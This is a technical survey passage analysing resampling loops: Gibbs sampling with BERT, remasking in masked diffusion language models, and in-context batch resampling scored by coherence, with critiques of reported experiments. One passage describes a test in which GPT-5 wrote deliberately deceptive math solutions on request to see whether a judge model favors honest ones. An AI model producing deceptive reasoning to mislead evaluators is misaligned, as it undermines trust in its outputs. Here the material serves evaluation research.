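Longer runs got stuck for longer. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) ran loops with BERT for 50,000 epochs, where each epoch has as many redraws as the sentence has tokens. Some loops kept exactly the same sentence for 5,000 epochs in a row, which is at least 55,000 redraws, since the shortest sentences they studied had 11 tokens.

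### Leaving the start and reaching the limit

Sana and colleagues report two findings at τ = 1 that seem to contradict each other. They describe the loop as mixing quickly because its text soon loses its original meaning, but they also describe a basin that takes exponentially long to leave.

The evidence for fast mixing comes from the distance between the current text and the starting text, again measured with vectors. At τ = 1, the distance after 10,000 steps levelled off as texts got longer. At τ = 1.4, the time to reach a fixed distance grew as n log n, as the fast-mixing theorem would predict.

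The basin consists of 100-token texts in which at least 90 tokens are exclamation marks. Sana and colleagues generated 200 texts with exactly 90 exclamation marks in random positions and calculated the expected change in that count after one step. The expected change was positive for every text, with a median of 0.066 and a minimum of 0.024. The largest possible value is 0.1, because the loop can add an exclamation mark only when it picks one of the ten other tokens. In the median text, a step is therefore at least about three times as likely to add an exclamation mark as to remove one.

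They conclude that the escape time grows exponentially with the length of the text. This requires the expected change to stay positive over a range of counts above 90 that widens with the length. They tested only one count and one length, so the measurements don't prove the conclusion, but it is plausible because the remaining exclamation marks make each new one more likely.

Both findings can be true because they describe different things. The distance from the start shows how fast the text stops resembling the one the loop began with. It would become large even if the loop went straight into a trap and stayed there, since a row of full stops has little in common with a web passage. The n log n growth is also weak evidence, because a random scan takes about n log n steps to replace every token once, wherever the loop goes afterwards.

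Sana and colleagues also tracked the topic of the text over 50 runs. For texts that began with food, a classifier's average score for that topic fell from 0.834 to 0.037 in 10,000 steps, and the other four starting topics also faded. The loss of the starting topic is clear, but their claim that the loops kept returning to politics is much less certain. They base it on 46 of the 50 runs scoring above 1/9 for politics at least once, which is a low threshold when the classifier checks each run about 50 times. At the end, the average politics score was above 1/9 only for the runs that began with food.

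As in the two-mode example, the share of time that a loop spends among the exclamation marks depends on the rates at which it enters and leaves them. If leaving is exponentially rare, their share of the stationary distribution is small only if entering is rarer still. Sana and colleagues did not measure either rate, so the share could be close to zero or close to one. If it is small, a loop that starts among the exclamation marks takes extremely long to mix. If it is large, the stationary distribution consists mostly of exclamation marks, and the readable text in shorter runs comes from loops that have not converged.

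Yamakoshi and colleagues have the best evidence against a degenerate limit. They collected 5,000 sentences of 11 tokens from long random-scan runs and compared them with the books and Wikipedia articles BERT was trained on. Word frequency ranks in the two sets correlated at 0.75, and the mix of grammatical constructions was also close. Human raters judged the sentences only 10 points less natural than Wikipedia sentences on a 100-point scale, though the gap was larger for longer sentences. A model whose conditionals conflict moderately can evidently still produce realistic text.

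These samples came from a modified loop, however. To free stuck runs, Yamakoshi and colleagues gave the loop a 0.1% chance in each epoch of restarting from a row of masks. This changes the stationary distribution to an average of the original loop's distributions at various times after a restart, with a mean time of about 1,000 epochs. Fewer than 1% of the periods between restarts last 5,000 epochs. The two loops would have almost the same stationary distribution if the original mixed in far fewer than 1,000 epochs, but the sentences that stayed frozen for 5,000 epochs suggest that it does not. The realistic samples therefore show what the original loop produces after roughly a thousand epochs, and its stationary distribution could be quite different.

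In runs that started from Wikipedia sentences, naturalness ratings also fell steadily over the first 1,000 epochs, so stopping early may produce more natural text than waiting for convergence.

### Incompatibility and slow mixing

BERT has both traps and incompatible conditionals, but traps can also occur when the conditionals are compatible. Neither of Sana and colleagues' theorems about mixing assumes incompatibility, and both apply to an ordinary Gibbs sampler. A joint distribution with a highly probable text surrounded by improbable ones would trap the loop in the same way.

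Real language has many such texts. Yamakoshi and colleagues give the example of "Papua New Guinea". Once the name appears, any two of its words make the third nearly certain, so a loop that redraws one token at a time rarely changes it. A perfect model of English would have almost the same conditionals, because the name is just as predictable in real text. McAllester (2022), in *Masked Language Modeling (MLM) Gibbs Sampling and Pseudo-Likelihood*, considers the ideal case where training recovers the true conditionals exactly. He states that Gibbs sampling still "mixes too slowly" for general language modelling, but gives no measurements.

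Li and colleagues prove a similar result for an Ising model, whose conditionals are compatible by construction. In their example, a group of yes-or-no variables has a strong tendency to match and a slight bias toward "yes". If more of the variables start at "no" than at "yes", a sampler that updates them all in parallel is likely to keep a "no" majority for a number of steps exponential in the size of the group. A sampler that redraws the whole group jointly can reach "yes" in one step with high probability. They offer the model as a simplified picture of text in which grammar or meaning ties several words together, so that changing only one gives a very unlikely sentence.

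The conditionals in the Polaris example, by contrast, are much less compatible than BERT's typical ones, but the loop removes 99% of its initial error in about eight redraws. So neither incompatibility nor slow mixing implies the other.

Even when the loop mixes quickly, incompatibility means that the limit can depend on the scan order and that the loop circulates between states. It also affects how common different texts are in the limit. If BERT gives one word twice the probability of another in some context, the text with the first word is twice as common in the limit when the conditionals are compatible, but the ratio may be different when they are not. Sana and colleagues prove that no joint distribution fits the conditionals, but they did not measure how much this changes the limit.

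It is easy to confuse the two problems in a short run. Wang and Cho also tried redrawing tokens from left to right and found that the random scan gave the most coherent text. The order can affect a short run even with compatible conditionals, so their comparison isn't evidence of incompatibility. To separate the effects, one could fix all but two tokens and allow 50 candidates for each. With only 2,500 states, one could calculate the limit exactly for each stopping point, as with the two yes-or-no answers. Any difference between those limits would come from incompatibility alone.

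The distinction affects how a user can fix a bad result. A loop stuck on "Papua New Guinea" could escape if the user redrew several linked tokens jointly or started again from masks, but neither would make BERT's conditionals compatible. Making the conditionals more consistent would not free the loop. Raising the temperature reduces both problems, because it shrinks δ and the margins that keep a loop trapped by the same proportion, but it also makes the text less coherent.

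A fixed source text can help the chain mix, much as the observed entries do in imputation. McAllester considers Gibbs sampling practical for machine translation, where the source sentence leaves far fewer plausible outputs. Li and colleagues point out that a user may need only one good translation. The loop can therefore be useful without reaching its stationary distribution.

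## Diffusion language models that mask and rewrite their own text

Masked diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens, as BERT does, but their training hides anything from a few tokens to the whole text. They can therefore write a text from nothing:

1. Start with a row of masks.
2. Predict a distribution for every masked position, given the visible tokens.
3. Pick some of the masked positions, either at random or where the predictions are most confident, and write a token into each.
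4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no masks remain.

This can be faster than writing from left to right because step 3 can fill many positions at once. But the new tokens may not fit together, since they are updated in parallel.

Once a token is visible, the model normally doesn't change it. In training, every visible token comes from a real text, so the best prediction for a visible position is the token already there, and standard samplers copy it. During generation, a visible token may be wrong, and the model then conditions on that mistake when it predicts the remaining tokens.

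This procedure draws each token once and stops, so it has no stationary distribution to reach. If the predictions were perfect and the model filled one position at a time, every order would give the distribution of the training data. With a real model, the order matters. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, added numbers of up to ten digits. Across four settings, LLaDA got 69% to 84% of the sums right when filling in the answer from left to right, and 89% to 99% when filling in the positions it was most confident about first.

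### Remasking as a loop

*Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (Zhou, Wu and Zanette, 2026) turns generation into a resampling loop whose state is a complete text. Each step hides each token with probability *t*, then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. If *t* is so small that a step rarely hides more than one token, the process is close to the random-scan loop that Wang and Cho ran with BERT. With a larger *t*, the loop redraws groups of tokens.

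If the predictions are perfect, the data distribution is stationary, for the same reason as in Gibbs sampling. The loop also has detailed balance, because the long-run frequency of moving from a text x to a text x′ is

Σ q(v) · q(x | v) · q(x′ | v), summed over all v,

which stays the same when x and x′ trade places. Here v is what remains of the text after hiding some tokens, q(v) is its probability, and q(x | v) is the true probability of the complete text given v.

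To be perfect in this sense, the model would have to draw all the hidden tokens from their joint distribution, but masked diffusion models draw each one separately.

### A bound on the error after each step

For a learned model, Zhou and colleagues bound the effect of a single step. Let KL be the divergence from the data distribution to the loop's current distribution, and KL′ the same divergence one step later. Then

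KL′ ≤ ρ · KL + ε.

The factor ρ is the share of the divergence that remains after hiding tokens. It lies between 0 and 1, because hiding tokens can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, and it falls as *t* rises. The other term, ε, is the model's average prediction error on masked versions of real texts. It usually rises with *t*, because the model sees less context.

The proof compares two ways of pairing a masked text with a complete one. The first pairs a real text with its masked version. The second masks the loop's current text and pairs the result with the model's completion. The divergence between the two kinds of pairs equals the divergence between the masked texts, which is ρ · KL, plus the prediction error ε. It also equals KL′ plus a term that is never negative, so KL′ is at most ρ · KL + ε.

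Suppose that ρ never exceeds some constant r below 1 and that ε is the same at every step. After n steps, the divergence is at most

rⁿ · KL₀ + ε · (1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹),

where KL₀ is its starting value. As n grows, this approaches ε/(1 − r). With r = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the floor is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. A loop that starts at a divergence of 5 is guaranteed to be below 1 after ten steps, but no number of steps brings the guarantee below 0.5. The true divergence may be lower than the guarantee. For a question with only one right answer, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that answer's probability, so a value of 0.5 means the loop gives the right answer about 61% of the time.

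However, Zhou and colleagues do not prove that such a constant exists. They show only that ρ is at most 1, and its value depends on the loop's current distribution, which changes at every step. It can be extremely close to 1, as in the two-mode problem from dependency networks. Suppose 20-token texts are either all "yes" or all "no", each half the time, and the loop is currently at "all yes" 90% of the time. Any visible token reveals which text it came from, so a step can correct the imbalance only if it hides all 20. With *t* = 0.5, that happens about once in a million steps, and the floor is about a million times ε. The algorithm that Zhou and colleagues run hides a fixed number of tokens at each level. When the text has one level per token, it always leaves at least one token visible after the start, so ρ would be exactly 1 in this example.

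The floor can be calculated exactly for two coins that always match. Let the model predict each coin perfectly: if it sees one coin it gives the other the same value, and if both are hidden it treats each as a fair flip. The loop starts with both hidden. A mismatch survives a step only if neither coin is hidden, and a new one appears half the time when both are. The chance of a mismatch therefore goes from m to

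(1 − t)² · m + t²/2,

and settles at t/(4 − 2t). In this case ρ is always (1 − t)² and ε is t² · ln 2.

| Chance of hiding each coin | Mismatches in the limit | Divergence in the limit | Floor from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 0.182 | 0.231 |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.027 | 0.036 |

The single-coin predictions are exact, so all the error here comes from filling in both coins independently. Hiding fewer coins reduces this error but slows the loop. At *t* = 0.1, both coins are hidden on only 1% of steps. A matching pair cannot change on the other 99%, so a run that reaches two heads will probably stay there for a long time.

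Because of this trade-off, Zhou and colleagues start with *t* close to 1 and lower it gradually. A small ρ matters most early on, when the text is far from the data distribution, and ε matters more later.

### Searching for a text that stays the same

The algorithm they test differs from the loop in their theorem in two ways. It fills each hidden position with the most probable token instead of sampling one, and it moves to the next value of *t* once several predictions in a row give the same complete text. It therefore searches for a fixed point, a text that the model reproduces after random tokens are hidden. The stationarity theorem doesn't describe this search. The one-step bound doesn't help much either, because always choosing the most probable token gives every other token probability zero, which makes ε infinite if a correct token is ever among them.

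They tested the algorithm on two kinds of puzzle, using small models with 6.8 million parameters. Sudoku-Hard consists of puzzles that force a standard solver to backtrack more than ten times. In 3-SAT, the model has to assign true or false to each of 20 variables so that 91 short conditions are all satisfied. The budget M limits how many extra times the loop repeats at each value of *t*. The full budget is 256 for Sudoku-Hard and 32 for 3-SAT.

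| Training | Decoding | Sudoku-Hard | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary, tokens frozen | 48.7% | 90.6% |
| Standard | Remasking, M = 1 | 19.7% | 86.0% |
| Standard | Remasking, full budget | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| Matched | Ordinary, tokens frozen | 51.2% | 79.7% |
| Matched | Remasking, full budget | 97.5% | 99.3% |

Matched training shows the model partly filled texts that it produced itself and scores its predictions at every position, including the visible ones. Zhou and colleagues report a rise from 19.7% to 93.5% on Sudoku-Hard, but 19.7% is the loop's result at its smallest budget. Ordinary decoding already solves 48.7%, so the improvement over normal use is about 45 percentage points, which is still very large. This improvement requires an average of 4,607 model evaluations per puzzle instead of 81.

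Further tests with the matched model support describing the loop as a search. Accuracy on Sudoku-Hard fell from 97.5% to 87.1% when the model sampled tokens instead of taking the most probable ones, although the paper attributes this to the model having trained without sampling. Without the stopping rule, accuracy was 93.3%, because further remasking sometimes moved the text away from a solution it had already reached. When given correct solutions with some tokens hidden and allowed to rewrite the visible ones, the model kept every visible Sudoku cell. On 3-SAT, with nothing hidden, it changed about one correct token in twenty.

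The results on ordinary programming tasks are less dramatic. Zhou and colleagues tested the loop on HumanEval+, a set of 164 coding problems, using LLaDA2.1-mini, a 16-billion-parameter model already trained to edit its own text. The loop scored 85.4%, against 82.9% for the developers' published high-quality mode. ReMDM, an earlier remasking method, scored 71.6%, and ProSeCo, the method Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues introduced in *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), scored 81.7%. The loop's lead over the published mode is about four problems, which could easily be due to chance.

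### Why remasking may never give the right frequencies

Zhang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They measure error with the reverse divergence, KL(loop‖data), which averages over the texts the loop produces instead of over real texts.

They assume that some text has zero probability under the data distribution, but that a remasking step has a positive chance of producing it whatever the current text is. The loop then gives that text positive probability after any finite number of steps. This makes one term in the average infinite, so the divergence is infinite too. Therefore, no finite amount of remasking can guarantee the right distribution.

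The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The theorem also doesn't distinguish common errors from very rare ones. The two-coin loop has an infinite reverse divergence whether the coins mismatch 50% of the time or 2.6%. An ordinary left-to-right model would fail the same test if it gave even one impossible text a probability of one in a trillion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that remasking may make incoherent texts less frequent.

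Their experiment shows how bad the starting point can be. They generated blocks of eight bits in which one bit records whether the number of ones among the others is odd or even. Filling in all eight bits independently, each with exactly the right probability, broke this rule in nearly half the blocks. They did not try remasking on this task. Accepting or rejecting whole blocks could remove the error completely, but they prove that the expected number of attempts is at least exponential in the strength of the dependence between the tokens. For 20 coins that always match, the expected number is 2¹⁹, more than half a million.

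The assumption can also fail. In the two-coin example, a last step that hides exactly one coin removes every mismatch and leaves heads and tails equally likely. Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, prove a stronger result for bit strings that obey a parity (odd-or-even) rule. A model that fills in tokens independently can sample these strings uniformly in a constant number of steps if it can remask tokens or change visible ones directly, but not otherwise. Their proof uses a predictor designed for the purpose, so it shows what is possible in principle, not what a trained model will do.

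The success on Sudoku and the impossibility result are compatible because solving a puzzle and sampling a distribution are different tasks. A Sudoku has one correct grid, and the loop only has to reach it and stop. If it reached the correct grid in 97.5% of runs on a given puzzle, its forward divergence would be only 0.025, but its reverse divergence would be infinite because the other 2.5% of runs would produce grids that have zero probability under the target distribution.

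A sampler has to produce each valid text with the right frequency, which a search for a fixed point isn't designed to do. Suppose 51% of the texts in the data are "all yes" and 49% are "all no". A model that predicts perfectly and always takes the most probable token will turn a row of masks into "all yes" every time. That answer is valid, but the model never writes "all no", which is almost half the distribution. The benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues use score single answers, so they could not detect this omission.

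### Hiding the least confident tokens

Random remasking often hides tokens that were already correct. Zhou and colleagues tried remasking only low-confidence tokens on Sudoku-Hard and found that extra computation then barely helped. Accuracy stayed at about 69% as the budget rose from 16 to 256, while accuracy with random remasking rose from 65.8% to 97.5%.

*Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found similarly small gains for three published methods on mathematics and coding benchmarks. One of them, WINO, predicts each visible token as if it were hidden and masks it again if its probability is below a threshold. With the usual blocks of 32 tokens, WINO's best accuracy was only about half a percentage point higher than that of ordinary decoding. WINO gained more with blocks of 128, but was still less accurate than ordinary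 decoding was with blocks of 32.

Most of the tokens that WINO hid came back unchanged. This isn't surprising when the threshold is 0.8 and the model takes the most probable token. WINO hides a token with a probability of 0.7, and the model puts it back unless the surrounding text has changed. The loop can repeat this forever, so WINO's code includes a rule that forces progress. Frković and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the model, not the rule for choosing tokens.

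### Training a model to correct itself

Some methods let the model replace a visible token without masking it first. The prediction then depends on the token being replaced, so it is no longer a full conditional. If the model keeps every token with the same extra probability, a loop that redraws one token at a time converges more slowly to the same limit. The limit shifts towards some tokens if the extra probability is higher for them than for others.

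Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revise, Don't Freeze*, measured how often LLaDA keeps or corrects its own mistakes. When it had written a wrong token with high confidence, it kept that token 70.1% of the time and replaced it with the right one 9.2% of the time. They then trained it briefly on texts containing its own confident errors, after which it kept the wrong token 17.0% of the time and replaced it with the right one 50.2% of the time.

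A simplified calculation shows how this could change the limit. Suppose the surrounding text stays fixed and a correct token becomes wrong on 5% of steps, both before and after training. In the long run, the token would be right 0.092/(0.092 + 0.05) = 65% of the time before training and 91% afterwards. The 5% is made up, and training may change that rate too.

The sampler that Yu and colleagues use predicts every position at every step, keeps the most confident predictions and masks the rest. The number it keeps grows until the text is complete. Like the search for a fixed point, it always takes the most probable token, so a version that kept the same number each time would either settle on one text or cycle through several. Without the extra training, the sampler often switched the same position back and forth between a word and a line break, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics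 problems, fell from 55.3% with ordinary decoding to 48.0%. With the training, accuracy rose to 68.3%.

ProSeCo also trains the model on its own output, but it corrects text in separate steps. Between the steps that reveal new tokens, the model completes the whole text and then rewrites every position several times. Schiff and colleagues prove that a closely related loop has the right stationary distribution, that of real texts with some tokens masked. In that loop, the corrector draws a clean text from its true distribution given the model's draft, and the program then masks the result again. ProSeCo's actual corrector fills in each position independently, and the program doesn't mask anything between rewrites. The theorem therefore explains the training objective better than where ProSeCo's loop settles.

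After this training, LLaDA did better than an ordinary fine-tuned version on all four benchmarks that Schiff and colleagues report, but much of the gain did not come from the loop:

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProSeCo training, no corrections | ProSeCo training with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| MBPP (code) | 56.9% | 57.4% | 69.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 88.9% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
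| MATH (mathematics) | 46.6% | 52.0% | 55.1% |

Their experiment with free text gives some evidence about frequencies. As the total number of steps rose from 128 to 1,024, the text's perplexity under GPT-2 Large, which is lower for more predictable text, fell from 23.1 to 10.9, compared with 14.8 for real text. The variety of tokens also dropped below that of real text. This suggests that the loop produces likely texts too often, much as lowering the temperature does. A separate measure of similarity to human writing still improved throughout, so the result was closer to real text overall despite being less varied.

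Other methods build corrections into the process that the model learns to reverse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*, corrupt the training texts with random wrong tokens as well as masks. To reverse this corruption, the model replaces some visible tokens directly, without ever remasking a token. *Provably adaptive sampling with uniform and remasking discrete diffusion models* (2026) adds a temporary mask that can turn into a random token during corruption, so the reverse process hides visible tokens and fills them in again.

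An exact reversal of either process would end at the data distribution. In practice, the model's predictions are imperfect, and it changes several tokens independently in each step. But the noise level falls on a fixed schedule, so Wang and colleagues' method doesn't need a loop to converge to a stationary distribution. More steps make each change smaller and the reversal more accurate, whereas in a remasking loop with a fixed *t*, more steps only bring the text's distribution closer to whatever limit the loop already has.

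## Resampling a batch of answers in context

A left-to-right chat model has a single joint distribution over texts, but a loop that redraws its answers can still have incompatible conditionals, because each redraw puts a different question last in the prompt. With more than two questions, the program must also choose an order in which to list the other questions and their current answers as examples. Shuffling the examples before every redraw averages out the effect of any particular order, and *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) promotes order-independent generation for a similar reason. But shuffling does not make the conditionals compatible. With two questions there is only one example, so the conflict between the Polaris and North Star answers would remain.

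### The chain rule

Qiu and colleagues assume both problems away. They treat the examples in a prompt as an unordered collection, and their chain rule removes any effect of which question comes last. Write σ(c, s)(a) for the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *s* when the prompt contains the answered questions *c*. For any two questions s₁ and s₂, the rule is

σ(c, s₁)(a₁) · σ(c + a₁, s₂)(a₂) = σ(c, s₂)(a₂) · σ(c + a₂, s₁)(a₁).

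Dividing shows what this means for the loop:

σ(c + a₁, s₂)(a₂) / σ(c + a₂, s₁)(a₁) = σ(c, s₂)(a₂) / σ(c, s₁)(a₁).

Let *c* contain the current answers to all the other questions. The left side is then the ratio of two full conditionals, and the right side is a factor depending only on a₂ divided by a factor depending only on a₁. A ratio of this form passes Arnold and Press's compatibility test, so a model with positive probabilities that obeys the chain rule has compatible conditionals.

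The converse is nearly true. If the full conditionals come from a joint distribution, predictions for shorter prompts calculated from that distribution obey the chain rule. The model's actual predictions for shorter prompts may be different, but a loop that always shows all the other answers never uses them. The full conditionals can therefore be compatible even if the model's own predictions violate the chain rule.

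### How far models break the rule

Wagner and colleagues tested the rule almost directly by filling in two neighbouring words in both orders. They rejected the hypothesis that the differences between the two results were centred on zero for all 18 models on Wikipedia text and for 16 of the 18 on recent news. The models included several sizes of Llama 2 and Flan-T5, prompted to fill in the blanks. These counts show that violations are widespread but don't measure their size. With more than 10,000 word pairs per model, even a slight bias in one direction is statistically significant, and the test would miss large differences that cancelled out.

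Other researchers have tested a consequence of the rule. Adding up both sides over every possible a₂ gives

σ(c, s₁)(a₁) = average over a₂ of σ(c + a₂, s₁)(a₁).

Under the martingale property, adding a model's own generated answers to its context does not change its predictions on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this by giving models 50 results from a biased coin, having them generate more, and comparing the generated results with those of a Bayesian model that had seen the same flips. Most models stayed within the expected range over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated on numbers from a normal distribution, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test with patients' symptoms and diagnoses written as text.

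Part of the reason may be that occasional departures from Bayesian prediction accumulate. Falck and colleagues point out that a model that departs this way with probability p at each step does so at least once in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is 1%, this probability is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

On ordinary questions, the violation of the martingale property may be short-lived. Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. On a question from a commonsense benchmark, its average prediction drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. *Position* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks trained for Bayesian prediction, whose forecasts became slightly too narrow over the first few steps before stabilising. A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but, as Kim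 and colleagues note, not sufficient.

The order of examples can matter too. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of rearranging a fixed set of examples from the effect of choosing different ones. In a resampling loop, the model should respond to the content of the other answers, but any response to their order is an error. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), the accuracy of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B differed drastically between four arrangements of the examples, three of which grouped them by task. Qiu and colleagues expect order to matter less when the examples are well mixed, as in their loop, so this experiment provides little evidence about their case.

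None of these tests measures how incompatible the loop's conditionals are. The martingale property compares prompts that contain different numbers of answers, whereas the prompts for the full conditionals all contain the same number. For example, suppose that when the model is given the answer to one of two yes-or-no questions, A and B, it gives the same answer to the other with probability 0.9. Asked each question alone, it answers "yes" to A 70% of the time and to B 50% of the time. Averaged over its answers to B, its probability of "yes" to A is 50% rather than 70%, so it breaks the martingale property, yet its full conditionals are compatible. The rectangle test for masked models would be more direct, and it would need only four prompts for a pair of yes-or-no questions in a batch, with the other answers held fixed.

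### Coherence

Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of its probability when the model answers the questions in sequence:

χ = log₂ σ(∅, s₁)(a₁) + log₂ σ(a₁, s₂)(a₂) + log₂ σ(a₁ + a₂, s₃)(a₃) + …

Here ∅ is a prompt with no answered questions. The order of the questions doesn't matter, because the chain rule lets any two neighbouring questions swap places without changing the total. The negative of coherence is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's own predictions.

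One of their examples is a question about which sauce someone uses for burgers and which for fries. Mayonnaise for both has a probability of 0.3. Two other choices for burgers and two for fries combine into four pairs with a probability of 0.175 each. Each alternative therefore has a total probability of 0.35 for its food, which makes it more popular than mayonnaise. But "mayonnaise for both" is the most coherent pair of answers, with a score of −1.74 compared with −2.51 for each of the other pairs.

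Their algorithm is the random-scan loop with each conditional raised to a power β. Its intended limit, the "softmax over coherence", gives each set of answers a probability proportional to 2^(βχ). As β grows, this probability concentrates on the most coherent sets. In the sauce example, the probability of mayonnaise for both is 30% at β = 1, 42% at β = 2 and 79% at β = 5.

The loop can take very long to reach that limit even when the chain rule holds exactly. Suppose each of the four pairs with mayonnaise on only one food has a probability of 0.001, with that probability taken from the four common pairs without mayonnaise. Starting from one of those common pairs, the loop takes about 700 steps on average to reach mayonnaise on both foods at β = 1, and about 120,000 at β = 2. It has to pass through one of the rare pairs, which sharpening makes even rarer.

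Coherence is also useful only if true answers are more coherent than typical false ones. Otherwise, Qiu and colleagues say, the loop may settle on coherent but wrong answers. They tested this on groups of about five related mathematics problems, for which GPT-5 had written either honest or deliberately deceptive solutions. A small judge model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored each solution alone. But putting related solutions together in context raised the probability of the honest ones more than that of the deceptive ones. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, and a model's unintended mistakes may be more coherent with each other.

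### What survives without the chain rule

Qiu and colleagues' convergence theorem applies when a series of single redraws can lead from any set of answers to any other. Under that condition, if the loop runs for N steps and the program picks one of the visited states at random, the distribution of that state approaches the softmax over coherence as N grows.

The proof has two parts. One shows that the loop has a unique stationary distribution, using only the fact that it can reach every state and sometimes redraws the same answer. The other shows that this distribution is the softmax over coherence. Take two sets of answers that differ only in question *s*, and put *s* last in the sequence. All the earlier terms of χ are then equal, so

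χ(first set) − χ(second set) = log₂ σ(rest, s)(a) − log₂ σ(rest, s)(a′).

The ratio of the two target probabilities therefore equals the ratio of the two redraw probabilities, which gives detailed balance. This step needs the chain rule because each comparison moves a different question to the end.

Qiu and colleagues say the algorithm converges to high-quality answers "regardless" of whether the rule holds exactly. The first part of the proof supports convergence, but it does not show that the answers are good or even coherent.

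Without the rule, coherence depends on the order of the questions. In the Polaris example, suppose the model says "yes" to either question half the time when it sees no other answer. If it answers the Polaris question first, two "yes" answers have a probability of 0.3 and two "no" answers 0.4. If it answers the North Star question first, both have a probability of 0.45. In the limit, the random-scan loop gives them probabilities of 0.274 and 0.538, which match neither order. The loop never uses the predictions made without other answers, so changing those predictions would change the coherence values for both orders but not the loop's limit.

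Raising β may not help either, as with the pair in which A usually copies B and B usually contradicts A, again with each answered "yes" half the time when asked alone. Disagreeing pairs of answers are the most coherent when A is answered first, and agreeing pairs are when B is answered first. The loop spends a quarter of its time on each of the four pairs of answers at every β, so sharpening never makes it settle on one. Real models are probably much closer to compatible than this, but experiments are needed to test whether the loop then improves their answers.

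### The experiment on school mathematics

Qiu and colleagues ran a version of the loop on GSM8K problems with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each run used 100 problems and lasted 40 rounds. In each round, the program kept a randomly chosen share of the current solutions and used them as examples to redraw the rest. They did 100 runs for each share, with new problems each time. Accuracy started at 24.86%.

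| Share kept | Final accuracy | Mean of each run's best round | Redraws per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35.58% | 45.90% | 30 |
| 45% | 33.56% | 41.56% | 22 |
| 65% | 31.86% | 38.40% | 14 |
| 85% | 27.72% | 34.62% | 6 |

The third column overstates what any one round achieved because it uses each run's best round, which the program can't identify without the correct answers. With 100 problems, chance alone moves a score of 35.6% up or down by about 5 percentage points. If every round had that same underlying accuracy and the errors were independent, the best of 40 rounds would average about 46%. This is only a rough comparison because successive rounds share some solutions, but it shows that a peak of 45.90% could occur even if accuracy never changed between rounds.

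The timing of the peaks is also weaker evidence than it seems for Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that most of the gain occurs in the first 20 rounds. With a quarter of the solutions kept, the best round averaged 19.6, but a round chosen at random between 0 and 40 would average 20. The reported standard error of 1.6 over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of 16 rounds, compared with 12 for a randomly chosen round, so many runs must have peaked near the beginning or the end.

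A second experiment measured the peak of the averaged curve separately from the peaks of individual runs, and added 200 held-out problems that never appeared as examples. With a quarter of the solutions kept, accuracy on the training problems reached 45.7% in the best round of the averaged curve, while the runs' own peaks averaged 56.2%. Held-out accuracy rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, depending on the share of solutions kept. This held-out gain is the best evidence that the loop improves something more general than its answers to one batch.

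Qiu and colleagues describe the rerun as the same setup, but its final training accuracy was 44.9% instead of 35.58%, a difference far too large to be chance. Held-out accuracy also started about 7 points above training accuracy, even though both sets were random samples of GSM8K. One possible explanation is that the program answered the held-out problems with the first solutions already in the prompt as examples. If so, some of the training gain came simply from having examples.

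The answer to one GSM8K problem also gives no evidence about the answer to another, so the loop cannot work by removing contradictions, as it might with Polaris and the North Star. The solutions can still share a method and a format. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% accuracy on GSM8K with its own prompts, so the loop may mostly have recovered an ability that the initial prompt failed to bring out. That would still be useful, but it is different from making a model's beliefs consistent.

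### Redrawing most of the batch at once

The theorem describes a loop that redraws one solution conditioned on the other 99. When the experiment's program kept 25 solutions, it redrew the other 75 in parallel, without conditioning any of them on the others' old or new versions. Qiu and colleagues expect parallel redrawing to approximate Gibbs sampling when the share kept is close to 100%. Their largest training gain came at 25%, the setting furthest from the theorem. That setting also redrew each problem five times as often as the 85% setting, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the share kept and how much from more redraws.

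Redrawing answers in parallel changes the limit even when the chain rule holds. Suppose the batch consists of pairs of questions whose answers always match. The model copies the other answer in the pair if it is in context, and otherwise answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. A loop that redraws one answer at a time removes every mismatch. The parallel loop creates new ones whenever it redraws both answers in a pair, as the remasking loop did with two coins. In the long run, about 30% of the pairs are mismatched if the program keeps a quarter of the answers each round, and about 4% if it keeps 85%.

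Parallel redrawing has much less effect on a feature shared by the whole batch. If all the solutions use the same format, any 25 of them are enough to show it to the model. Parallel redrawing therefore weakens agreement between particular answers but still lets a common style spread. The positivity argument still shows that this loop has a single limit, but that limit is not the softmax over coherence.

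The theorem also applies temperature differently. It raises the probability of each whole answer to the power β, whereas ordinary temperature settings sharpen the distribution one token at a time. The two methods give different distributions over worked solutions of many tokens, and sharpening each token separately can make compatible conditionals incompatible.

### Collapse and anchoring

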